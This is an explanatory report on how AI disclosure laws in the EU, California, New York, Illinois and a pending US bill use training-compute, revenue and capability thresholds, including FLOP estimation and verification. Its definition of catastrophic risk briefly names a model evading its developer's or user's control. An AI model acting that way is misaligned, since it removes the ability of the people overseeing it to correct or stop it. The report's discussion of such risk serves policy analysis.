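# Compute, Revenue and Capability Thresholds in AI Disclosure Laws

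## What a disclosure trigger is and which regimes use one

A disclosure trigger is the legal test, applied to an AI developer or one of its models, that decides whether the developer must give information to a regulator or the public. Several governments now require developers of the most powerful AI models to report how they test for dangerous abilities, what they do about the dangers they find, and what has gone wrong. But many firms, universities and hobbyists build or adapt AI models, and very little of that work could cause a disaster. A law that covered everyone would make the few reports that matter hard to find and cost small developers money for no benefit. Each law therefore sets a test for who must report, and the tests in use are based on how much computing went into training a model, how much money its developer earns or spends, and what the model can do.

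Cut-offs like these are common in regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule: compare some quantity with a fixed value, and give whoever exceeds it more scrutiny. In two of its examples, American businesses reach the Fair Labor Standards Act's enterprise threshold for record-keeping at $500,000 in annual revenue, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra supervision from the Federal Reserve.

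A regulator can usually read a bank's size from its balance sheet, but nobody knows how dangerous a new AI model is until someone has tested it. Disclosure laws are meant to make developers do that testing and report the results. If a law applied only once a model was proven dangerous, the regulator would already need the information that disclosure is supposed to provide. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the wider problem as an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may lock in bad policy and governments that wait may leave people exposed. Disclosure laws are an attempt to resolve this dilemma by producing the evidence.

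The trigger also has to depend on something people know early. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, it is hard to expect a developer to manage its training data in a certain way if it learns only after release that the rules applied. In practice, the trigger is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for danger.

### The terms the laws use

The American laws define a foundation model in nearly identical words, as an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output, and can be adapted to many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. European law has a close equivalent, the general-purpose AI model.

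Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. It usually begins with a long run over a huge body of text and other data. Post-training comes next and includes fine-tuning (more training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (rewarding the outputs the developer wants). Computing power used in both stages counts toward the threshold in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI legislation, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

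Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The laws use the total number of operations, written as a power of ten. People often confuse this total with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. American laws set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 20,000 such chips would take about two months.

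The American laws focus on catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, one above the 10^26 threshold, will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes falls in a company's share price and harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere. Europe's list of harms is wider and includes violations of fundamental rights and damage to the environment.

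### The parts of a trigger

Any trigger has five parts, and two laws that look the same can differ in any of them.

The measure is the part of a trigger that gets the most attention. Bommasani and colleagues sort possible measures into properties of the developer (such as headcount), costs of development (such as training compute), properties of the model (such as its score on a test of hacking ability) and impact (such as its number of users). The next part is the threshold, the value at which the duty begins.

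A trigger can apply to a model or a company. The European classification applies to a model. Under the American state laws, whoever trains a frontier model becomes a "frontier developer", and that person or firm takes on duties that concern only its frontier models. California, for example, encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents with their smaller models but does not require them to.

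Disclosure triggers take effect at different times. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model, provided it intends to use enough compute. It can therefore have that status months before the model exists, though its first model report is due only at release. The EU's trigger can apply even earlier, because planning a large enough training run can be sufficient. *Article 52*, the European Commission's online copy of the AI Act's classification procedure, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. California's revenue test instead uses the preceding calendar year, so a company whose annual revenue first reaches $500 million in March does not move up a tier until the following January.

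Finally, someone must be able to update the thresholds as the technology changes. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a pending U.S. House bill, would let a Commerce Department official raise the compute and monetary thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

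### Entry and escalation

Most of these laws contain more than one trigger. An entry trigger determines which developers the law covers, and an escalation trigger determines which of them have additional obligations.

In California's SB 53, the entry trigger is 10^26 operations of training compute. The escalation trigger is annual gross revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, which makes the company a "large frontier developer". New York and Illinois use the same two triggers. New York originally based its definition of a large developer on compute, but an amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. H.R. 9925 has two escalation steps, each of which combines revenue with spending on AI development.

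The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on providers whose models use more compute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, puts the threshold for the Act's basic duties at 10^23 operations and for its heaviest duties at 10^25, though officials can also designate models below the upper threshold. American providers move up a tier when their revenue grows, so a well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing could be in Europe's top tier and America's lower one with the same model.

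SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish model reports and report critical safety incidents. CSIS combines the compute and revenue triggers when it describes the law more narrowly, as covering only models above 10^26 operations whose developers have at least $500 million in revenue.

The main civil-penalty clause in the California, New York and Illinois texts names only large frontier developers, which leaves out the lower tier. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report an incident, but that clause provides no fine if it fails to do so. H.R. 9925 would close the gap with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for any frontier developer, and each further day would count as a new violation.

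### What a covered developer owes

Some of the information goes to the public and some only to officials, and the split matters for who can check it.

The main public document is the safety framework, which the American laws call a frontier AI framework. A large frontier developer must publish on its website how it decides whether a model has catastrophic capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. It must also follow the framework it publishes. The other public document is the model report, due at or before release. An ordinary frontier developer need only give a way to contact it, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A large one must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators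 took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from both documents.

Incident reports go to officials, and the state laws exempt them from public-records requests. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allow 72 hours, and all three states cut the time to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. For example, theft of model weights qualifies under the state laws only if it results in death or bodily injury. H.R. 9925 drops that condition, so a theft would become reportable once the developer had good reason to believe it had happened.

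Large developers also send officials a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Under the state laws, these summaries are the only routine way a government learns about models that a company uses but has not released.

Some laws also require developers to notify the regulator that they are covered. New York and Illinois require a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and each state will publish a list of those who have filed. California requires no such filing, so a company there works out for itself whether it is covered, and an outsider may see only that no report has appeared. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, with a redacted report for both the public and the state.

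The EU AI Act leans toward disclosure to regulators rather than to the public. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, draws this contrast with California's published reports in *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure*. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of training content as requirements for every general-purpose model. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. Of these disclosures, the training summary is the main one the public can read.

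### The regimes as of December 2026

| Regime | Entry trigger | Escalation trigger | Status | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute, about 10^23 operations | Training compute above 10^25 (a rebuttable presumption), or designation | In force; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | European Commission; the public for training summaries |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year | In force since 1 January 2026 | Public; Office of Emergency Services |
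| New York RAISE Act | Training compute above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Training compute above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | Public; state emergency management agency; Attorney General |
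| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Training compute of 10^26, for its safety duties | None for those duties | In force since 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| H.R. 9925 (US federal bill) | Training compute above 10^26 | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; then above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Pending in House committee | Public; Department of Commerce; state attorneys general who opt in |

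Europe is furthest along in enforcement. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, has begun to use its powers. It made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

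In the United States, only California's law is in force, and two more take effect within weeks. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its framework and audit requirements are delayed until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Congress, H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois can each accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own rules on incident reports, and that Illinois can also do so for frameworks and audits.

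### Four standards for judging a trigger

A good trigger would meet four standards, and the chapters on each kind of test apply them.

1. It tracks catastrophic potential. The models and developers it selects are the ones that could cause a catastrophe. Missing one of them is under-coverage.
2. Developers and regulators can measure it early, ideally before training begins, while there is still time to act on the answer.
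3. It is hard to evade. A developer cannot slip under the line by rearranging its accounts or its training, and an outsider can check the result.
4. It spares harmless developers. Catching them is over-coverage.

Lawmakers have written versions of all four standards into the statutes. H.R. 9925 combines the first and last by directing the official who adjusts its thresholds to cover those whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude those whose activities do not. The review clause in AGORA's copy of SB 53 calls for definitions that allow earlier and simpler determinations and that parties other than the developer can verify. On verification, Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and warn that such a rule can fail because hardly any company declares itself covered.

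The standards conflict. A developer can estimate training compute for its own budget before training starts, but an outsider may need access to the data center to confirm the figure. An outsider can rerun a capability test, but only once the model exists. An auditor can check revenue in the accounts, but revenue indicates very little about what any particular model can do.

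## How training compute is counted and checked

Developers and outsiders have to estimate a model's training compute because no meter measures it directly. They work either from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains both methods. The study is outside advice to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's views, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same two formulas.

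### Estimating from the model and its data

The parameter formula is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Calculating how each parameter should then change takes about twice as many, or 4 more.

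Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to the others, which grows with the length of the text. When Erben and colleagues included that computation, they got 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula's estimate was only about 6% too low.

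Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks. For these models, the formula uses only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens. The correct total is 4.5 × 10^24, which is under the European threshold. Using all trillion parameters by mistake would give 9 × 10^25, which is twenty times too high.

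### Estimating from the chips

The hardware formula is:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations per second a chip can theoretically perform. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60% for language models.

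Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A cluster of 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation does:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 operations per second

At that rate, the cluster reaches 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about a month. xAI had a cluster of this size running in July 2024. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which would have taken about 68 days at the same utilisation.

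The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Chips run roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a month of 8-bit training can count as up to twice as many operations as a month of 16-bit training on the same chips. According to Erben and colleagues, precision makes little difference to how good a model is when the number of operations is the same, which is a reason to count all operations equally.

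The two formulas should agree, and they roughly do. Across 23 models for which both could be calculated, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. The parameter formula needs only a training plan, so a developer can apply it before buying computing time, but it requires design and data details that companies guard closely. The hardware formula reveals less and works for any training method, but it cannot separate the compute used by two jobs that share the same chips. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula for regulation but want developers to report both.

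### What goes into the total

The formulas give the compute used in a single piece of training. The rules must also specify which pieces to add together, and the Commission's guidelines do this in much more detail than California's SB 53, which has only one clause on the question. According to the copy at Counsel Stack, a legal database, the total "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

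Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the Act on them.

| Use of compute | Commission guidelines (for the 10^25 line) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
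| Main pretraining run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including rejected samples | No mention |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | No mention |
| Training the models that go into a merged model | Counts | No mention; perhaps a "material modification" |
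| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | No mention |
| Training reward models | Does not count | No mention |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Does not count | No mention |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | No mention |

Under both rules, a model's total training compute can keep growing after the main training run. The Commission treats everything a provider later does to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a provider that starts below the threshold has to keep counting.

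The amount of compute that later training stages add varies enormously. Tülu 405B is a version of Llama 3.1 405B that went through a round of preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this round took about 5 × 10^20 operations, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training. Reinforcement learning for reasoning can take far more compute because the model must generate long attempts at a problem to learn from. Each token it generates takes about 2 operations per parameter, and each token it then trains on takes another 6. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth of its compute for the R1 model on post-training.

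The share of training compute used outside pretraining was probably rising across the industry. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article by the research group Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind, estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. A developer that counted only its pretraining run would once have missed between 1% and 10% of its total training compute, but could now miss much more.

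A developer can also merge existing models, either by averaging their weights or by combining them into a mixture-of-experts model. The Commission adds up the compute used to produce all the weights that go in. Erben and colleagues would do the same for averaged models, counting any shared ancestor only once. For a mixture-of-experts model, they would count only the largest component. If a developer built one from ten separately trained models of 9 × 10^24 operations each, the Commission's method would give 9 × 10^25 operations and theirs 9 × 10^24. They admit that their rule could let a developer hide compute, but they chose it because they saw no sign of anyone doing so.

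If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, since the developer needed them all to find the 10. If the whole experiment fails and the developer discards all of its output, the Commission counts none of the compute. It also excludes research that improves a model only through what the staff learned from it. The excluded compute can be large in absolute terms, but without these exclusions a developer would have to divide years of shared research among its models.

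The European total excludes the compute used to train reward models, which are separate models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. This exclusion is more doubtful, because a reward model's quality directly affects what the scored model learns. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

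### A model that the two rules count differently

The two rules are most likely to give different results when a model is trained on synthetic data. Microsoft's phi-4 is an extreme case. Generating its synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining, according to Epoch AI.

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 2.25 × 10^25 to generate private training data. By the Commission's method, the total is about 1.1 × 10^26. If California's SB 53 is read to cover only the items it names, the total is 9 × 10^25, and the developer has not trained a frontier model. The choice of method matters only in California, because both totals are far above the European threshold. If every number were ten times smaller, the choice would matter only in Europe, where counting the data generation would raise the total from 9 × 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^25, which is above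 the threshold.

It is not certain whether California's law counts the compute used to generate training data. "Shall include" sets a minimum, and a court could decide that generating the data is part of the original training run, so a cautious developer would count it.

The European rule also has a gap because it does not count public synthetic data. The developer in this example could take 2.25 × 10^25 operations off the total by publishing its dataset, without changing the model. The Commission excludes such data because nobody can reliably tell it from other data once it is on the internet.

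Erben and colleagues advised against counting any of the compute used to generate synthetic data. They see generating the data as closer to building a dataset than to training, because a developer can store it and reuse it for other models. The compute is also hard to measure. For example, UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers for preference training, came from 17 models, many of them closed models whose owners do not disclose their compute. But a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, and the Commission followed the recital.

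### The margin of error

The Commission accepts any estimation method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold, and still have complied. SB 53's definitions don't specify an estimation method or a margin of error.

A 30 percent margin is fairly strict, given that the two formulas differ by a factor of about 1.4 on models with public details. A developer with its own logs should be able to estimate compute more accurately than that. The margin matters only for models close to a threshold, and disputes over what to include can change a total by about as much.

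### Who can check the figure

Regulators currently rely mainly on developers for compute figures. A provider that expects to cross the European threshold must give the Commission an estimate to two significant figures and describe its method. The AI Office can also request a model's technical documentation, which covers computing resources and energy use, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep that documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A developer that estimates its open model falls just below the threshold therefore does not have to keep the records that would best test that estimate, although the Office can still demand information. California does not require developers to include a compute figure in the public model report.

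In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to verify what developers report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that compute has no accounting standard and that even divisions of the same company may record it differently.

A regulator can check a developer's compute figure by asking for the results of both formulas and comparing them. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That test would catch only large errors, since the European and American thresholds themselves differ by a factor of ten. A dishonest developer could also pass it by inventing two figures that agree.

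**Cloud records.** Most developers rent at least some of their chips, and cloud companies already record how many chips each customer used, of what type and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now. They give an upper limit on the compute used in a training run, but not the exact amount, since the customer may have used the same chips for other work. Classifiers can help separate the two. They have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. A developer can also split a run between cloud companies or use its own data centre, and Google is both a cloud company and a developer. Checking is harder still for European regulators because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

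**Outside estimates.** Epoch AI publishes the best-known independent figures. Its *Estimation* explains that staff use the developer's own number if there is one and otherwise apply whichever formula the public details allow. When there are almost no details, they can estimate compute from test scores. For each test, they fit a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then read off how much compute a model with a given score would normally have needed. Regulators could use the same method to spot models that score higher than their reported compute would predict. A high score would not prove that the developer had under-reported its compute, because a more efficient training method could have the same effect.

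Epoch AI gives each compute estimate a 90% confidence range: a factor of 3 either way when the training details are good, 10 when some are missing, and 31 when the estimate is mostly inference, as it is for GPT-4. For a model with a central estimate of 3 × 10^25, the narrowest range runs from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25, which barely fits between the two legal thresholds. The middle range runs from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26, so the model could be below both thresholds or above both. Epoch AI also leaves synthetic data out of its totals, so even a perfect estimate would not quite match the quantity in European law.

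Estimates like these have become harder to make because laboratories publish less. A United Nations University summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Parameter count and dataset size are the two inputs to the parameter formula, and training duration is one input to the hardware formula. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of developers' openness, lists training compute among the subjects on which companies disclose least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the index also changed its questions and added new companies that year, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

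xAI shows how far apart outsiders can end up. Some observers suggested that the company had completed a run of 10^27 operations, while others put it closer to 10^26, as reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. At the lower figure it is not even clear that the run was over the American line. Epoch AI has also begun to estimate the total computing capacity of five leading developers from power disclosures and financial filings, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That helps to show who could train a very large model, but the totals mix training with research and with serving customers, so they do not give the compute of any one model.

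**Hardware verification.** The most ambitious proposals would have chips record their own operations. H100s already contain performance counters that do this, but they were designed for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat because firmware can access them. A stronger design would route all the chip's instructions and data through a separate processor in a tamper-proof case. Nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips have the feature. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training run and check whether they get the same result. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists this among the methods it collects from proposals for international agreements.

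All of these checks work better on training runs that a developer has declared than on undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known firms, but at least hundreds of thousands have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would reach 10^25 operations in about a month and 10^26 in about ten months.

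## Compute lines in law: 10^25 in Europe, 10^26 in the United States

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, but their different legal effects matter at least as much. In the EU, training with more than 10^25 operations counts as evidence that a model is among the most capable in the world, and the developer may try to prove otherwise. In California, New York and Illinois, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model by definition. Its developer can dispute the operation count, but showing that the model is weak does not change its classification.

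The European Commission can also designate a capable model that used less than 10^25 operations, but no official in the three states can designate a model below the 10^26 threshold, such as one that used 9 × 10^25, even if it looks dangerous.

### The European entry marker

The systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose AI models, which the AI Act defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers can't easily check a model against that definition, so the European Commission's guidelines add a more concrete test. A model probably qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

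This marker is much less firm than the 10^25 threshold, because it appears only in non-binding guidelines and has exceptions both above and below it. A model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech exceeds the marker but is not general-purpose, because it does only one thing. The Commission treats a music generator the same way. An unusually versatile model below the marker would still be general-purpose.

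The Commission chose 10^23 as roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. That estimate is high, because by the parameter formula a billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The consultation draft proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because the examples below 10^23 came from academic groups and research non-profits, whose models it did not think the Act should cover.

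### From 10^25 to a decision

Capability is still the legal test for the upper tier. Under *Article 51*, the classification rule published online by the European Commission, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The law presumes that a model above 10^25 operations has them.

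A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the threshold, which can happen before training starts. Large training runs need planning and reserved computing power, so the guidelines ask providers to estimate the total compute before pretraining begins. The provider should notify the Commission if the estimate is above 10^25, and otherwise has to keep counting the compute it uses.

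The advance notice matters because a cluster of 100,000 H100s passes 10^25 FLOP in about three days. If the two-week notification period began only then, the run could be close to 6 × 10^25 FLOP before the Commission heard about it.

A company that trains a model purely for its own research has a reasonable argument that it owes no early notice. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a provider is someone who places a model on the EU market. The notice requirement therefore seems to apply only if the company plans to release the model in Europe. The argument is weaker if the company uses the model internally in a process essential to a service it sells, because the European Commission treats that use as placing the model on the market.

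A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the European Commission. Under the Commission's copy of Article 52, the provider must show that, because of the model's specific characteristics, it "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks.

The provider's obvious argument is that its model is not capable enough to be among the most advanced. Before training, the provider can support this only with forecasts, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, training techniques and any tools it will use. The Commission then considers how far the compute exceeds 10^25, along with anything else that affects capability, and asks whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question.

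A provider cannot avoid the classification by promising good safeguards. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with strong safeguards still presents systemic risks, and those safeguards are among the provider's obligations after classification. Otherwise, the most careful developers could use their safeguards to avoid the rules that let the Commission check them.

The standard for "most advanced" rises as the technology improves, but the threshold in the Act stays the same until the Commission changes it. The presumption should therefore become easier to rebut each year for a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, as the gap between it and the leading models grows. This gives the presumption some flexibility that a plain definition lacks. However, a developer that advertises its model as state of the art will struggle to convince the Commission that the model is not among the most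 advanced.

**The Commission's decision.** Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, give it a hearing and let it see the file. The provider's duties continue in the meantime. A rejection confirms that they applied from the moment the model met the threshold, and an acceptance ends them only from the day the provider learns of it. A provider therefore can't use a weak argument to delay compliance. Even if it notifies in March and the Commission accepts its arguments in September, it must comply during those six months.

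The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information turns out to have been seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its acceptance. It can also designate the model later.

A provider that should have notified but didn't may face a fine. The Commission can classify its model anyway, and the duties then apply from the time the model met the threshold.

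Under Article 52, a provider whose model the Commission has designated for its capabilities or impact can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider that fails to rebut the 10^25 presumption has no equivalent right, even though its model will also fall behind the most capable models.

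The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list need not include models whose providers successfully rebutted that classification. An outsider who finds a large model missing from the list therefore can't tell whether the provider's rebuttal succeeded, the provider failed to notify the Commission, or the model was trained with less compute than people thought.

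### The American definition

The state laws have no comparable procedure because a model's status under them depends only on its training compute. California and New York define a frontier model in the same words, as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The Illinois definition is almost identical.

The AI Act counts floating-point operations, so a developer that trained partly in integer arithmetic could argue that some of its work fell outside the European total. That argument fails in the three states, whose laws also count integer operations. The difference is mostly theoretical for now, because developers train today's large models almost entirely in floating point.

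| Question | EU, above 10^25 | California and New York, above 10^26 | Illinois, above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does crossing do? | Creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities | Makes the model a frontier model | Makes the model a frontier model |
| Can the developer contest it? | Yes, with evidence about the model | Only by disputing the count | Only by disputing the count |
| Can officials cover a model below the threshold? | Yes, by designation | No | No |
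| When does coverage begin? | Notice once crossing is foreseeable; heavier duties at crossing | When training starts, if the developer intends to cross | When training of a frontier model starts |
| Must the developer give notice of crossing? | Yes, within two weeks | No | No |

The states differ slightly on when coverage begins during training. In the Counsel Stack copy of California's definitions, a frontier developer is someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. New York repeats this definition. The engrossed Illinois bill covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model but does not mention intent.

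The word "intends" makes California's test more subjective than Europe's. Suppose a developer has planned 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and thinks it will probably add 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning if the early results are good. The European test depends on what the provider can reasonably foresee, so a provider in a similar position near 10^25 would have to notify. In California, the developer could say it hasn't yet formed an intention. It would still become a frontier developer when the reinforcement learning took the total past 10^26, so the ambiguity could only delay that status.

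Abandoned training runs are another odd case. A California company that starts a run planned at 2 × 10^26 is a frontier developer from the first day. If it gives up at 8 × 10^25, it has not used enough compute to qualify and no longer intends to, so on a plain reading its status lapses unless it has trained another frontier model. Illinois law leaves more room for dispute, because the company started training something that would have been a frontier model but never became one. This may matter little while the model is unreleased, but an incident during the run could make the company's status important.

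A developer can qualify as a frontier developer without releasing a model in the state. New York's law, however, covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities there, as well as Empire AI, the state's public research computing consortium. None of these provisions exempts a developer on the ground that its model is harmless.

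New York's administrators have somewhat more freedom than California's, but not over the definition. Section 1429 of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows the new office in the Department of Financial Services to make rules to implement the law and to consider additional reporting requirements. The office could plausibly use this power to ask covered developers for their compute figures, but not to cover a developer whose largest model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 line.

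### Where 10^26 came from

The American threshold of 10^26 operations began as a placeholder in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about their training of powerful "dual-use foundation models", their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. It defined these models by capability, as large, general models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping people make biological weapons. The order directed the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for reporting, and the 10^26 figure would apply until it did.

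The order also had two interim figures that the state laws did not adopt. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, had a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations. Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second, which is almost exactly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The government would have learned from these reports who was able to train a frontier model, even if they had not declared one.

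In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, again with a threshold of 10^26. It never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025.

EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed the order. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, then the best-known leading model, is about 2 × 10^25, which falls between the two thresholds. The European threshold was low enough to cover the leading models of the time, while the American one was set for the next generation. This difference in scope, rather than different measurements of the same danger, explains much of the tenfold gap.

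California first tried to put 10^26 into a statute with SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. An early version would also have covered models that could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024, which would have let the compute threshold fall as training methods improved. Legislators removed that wording and passed a bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some modified versions of those models.

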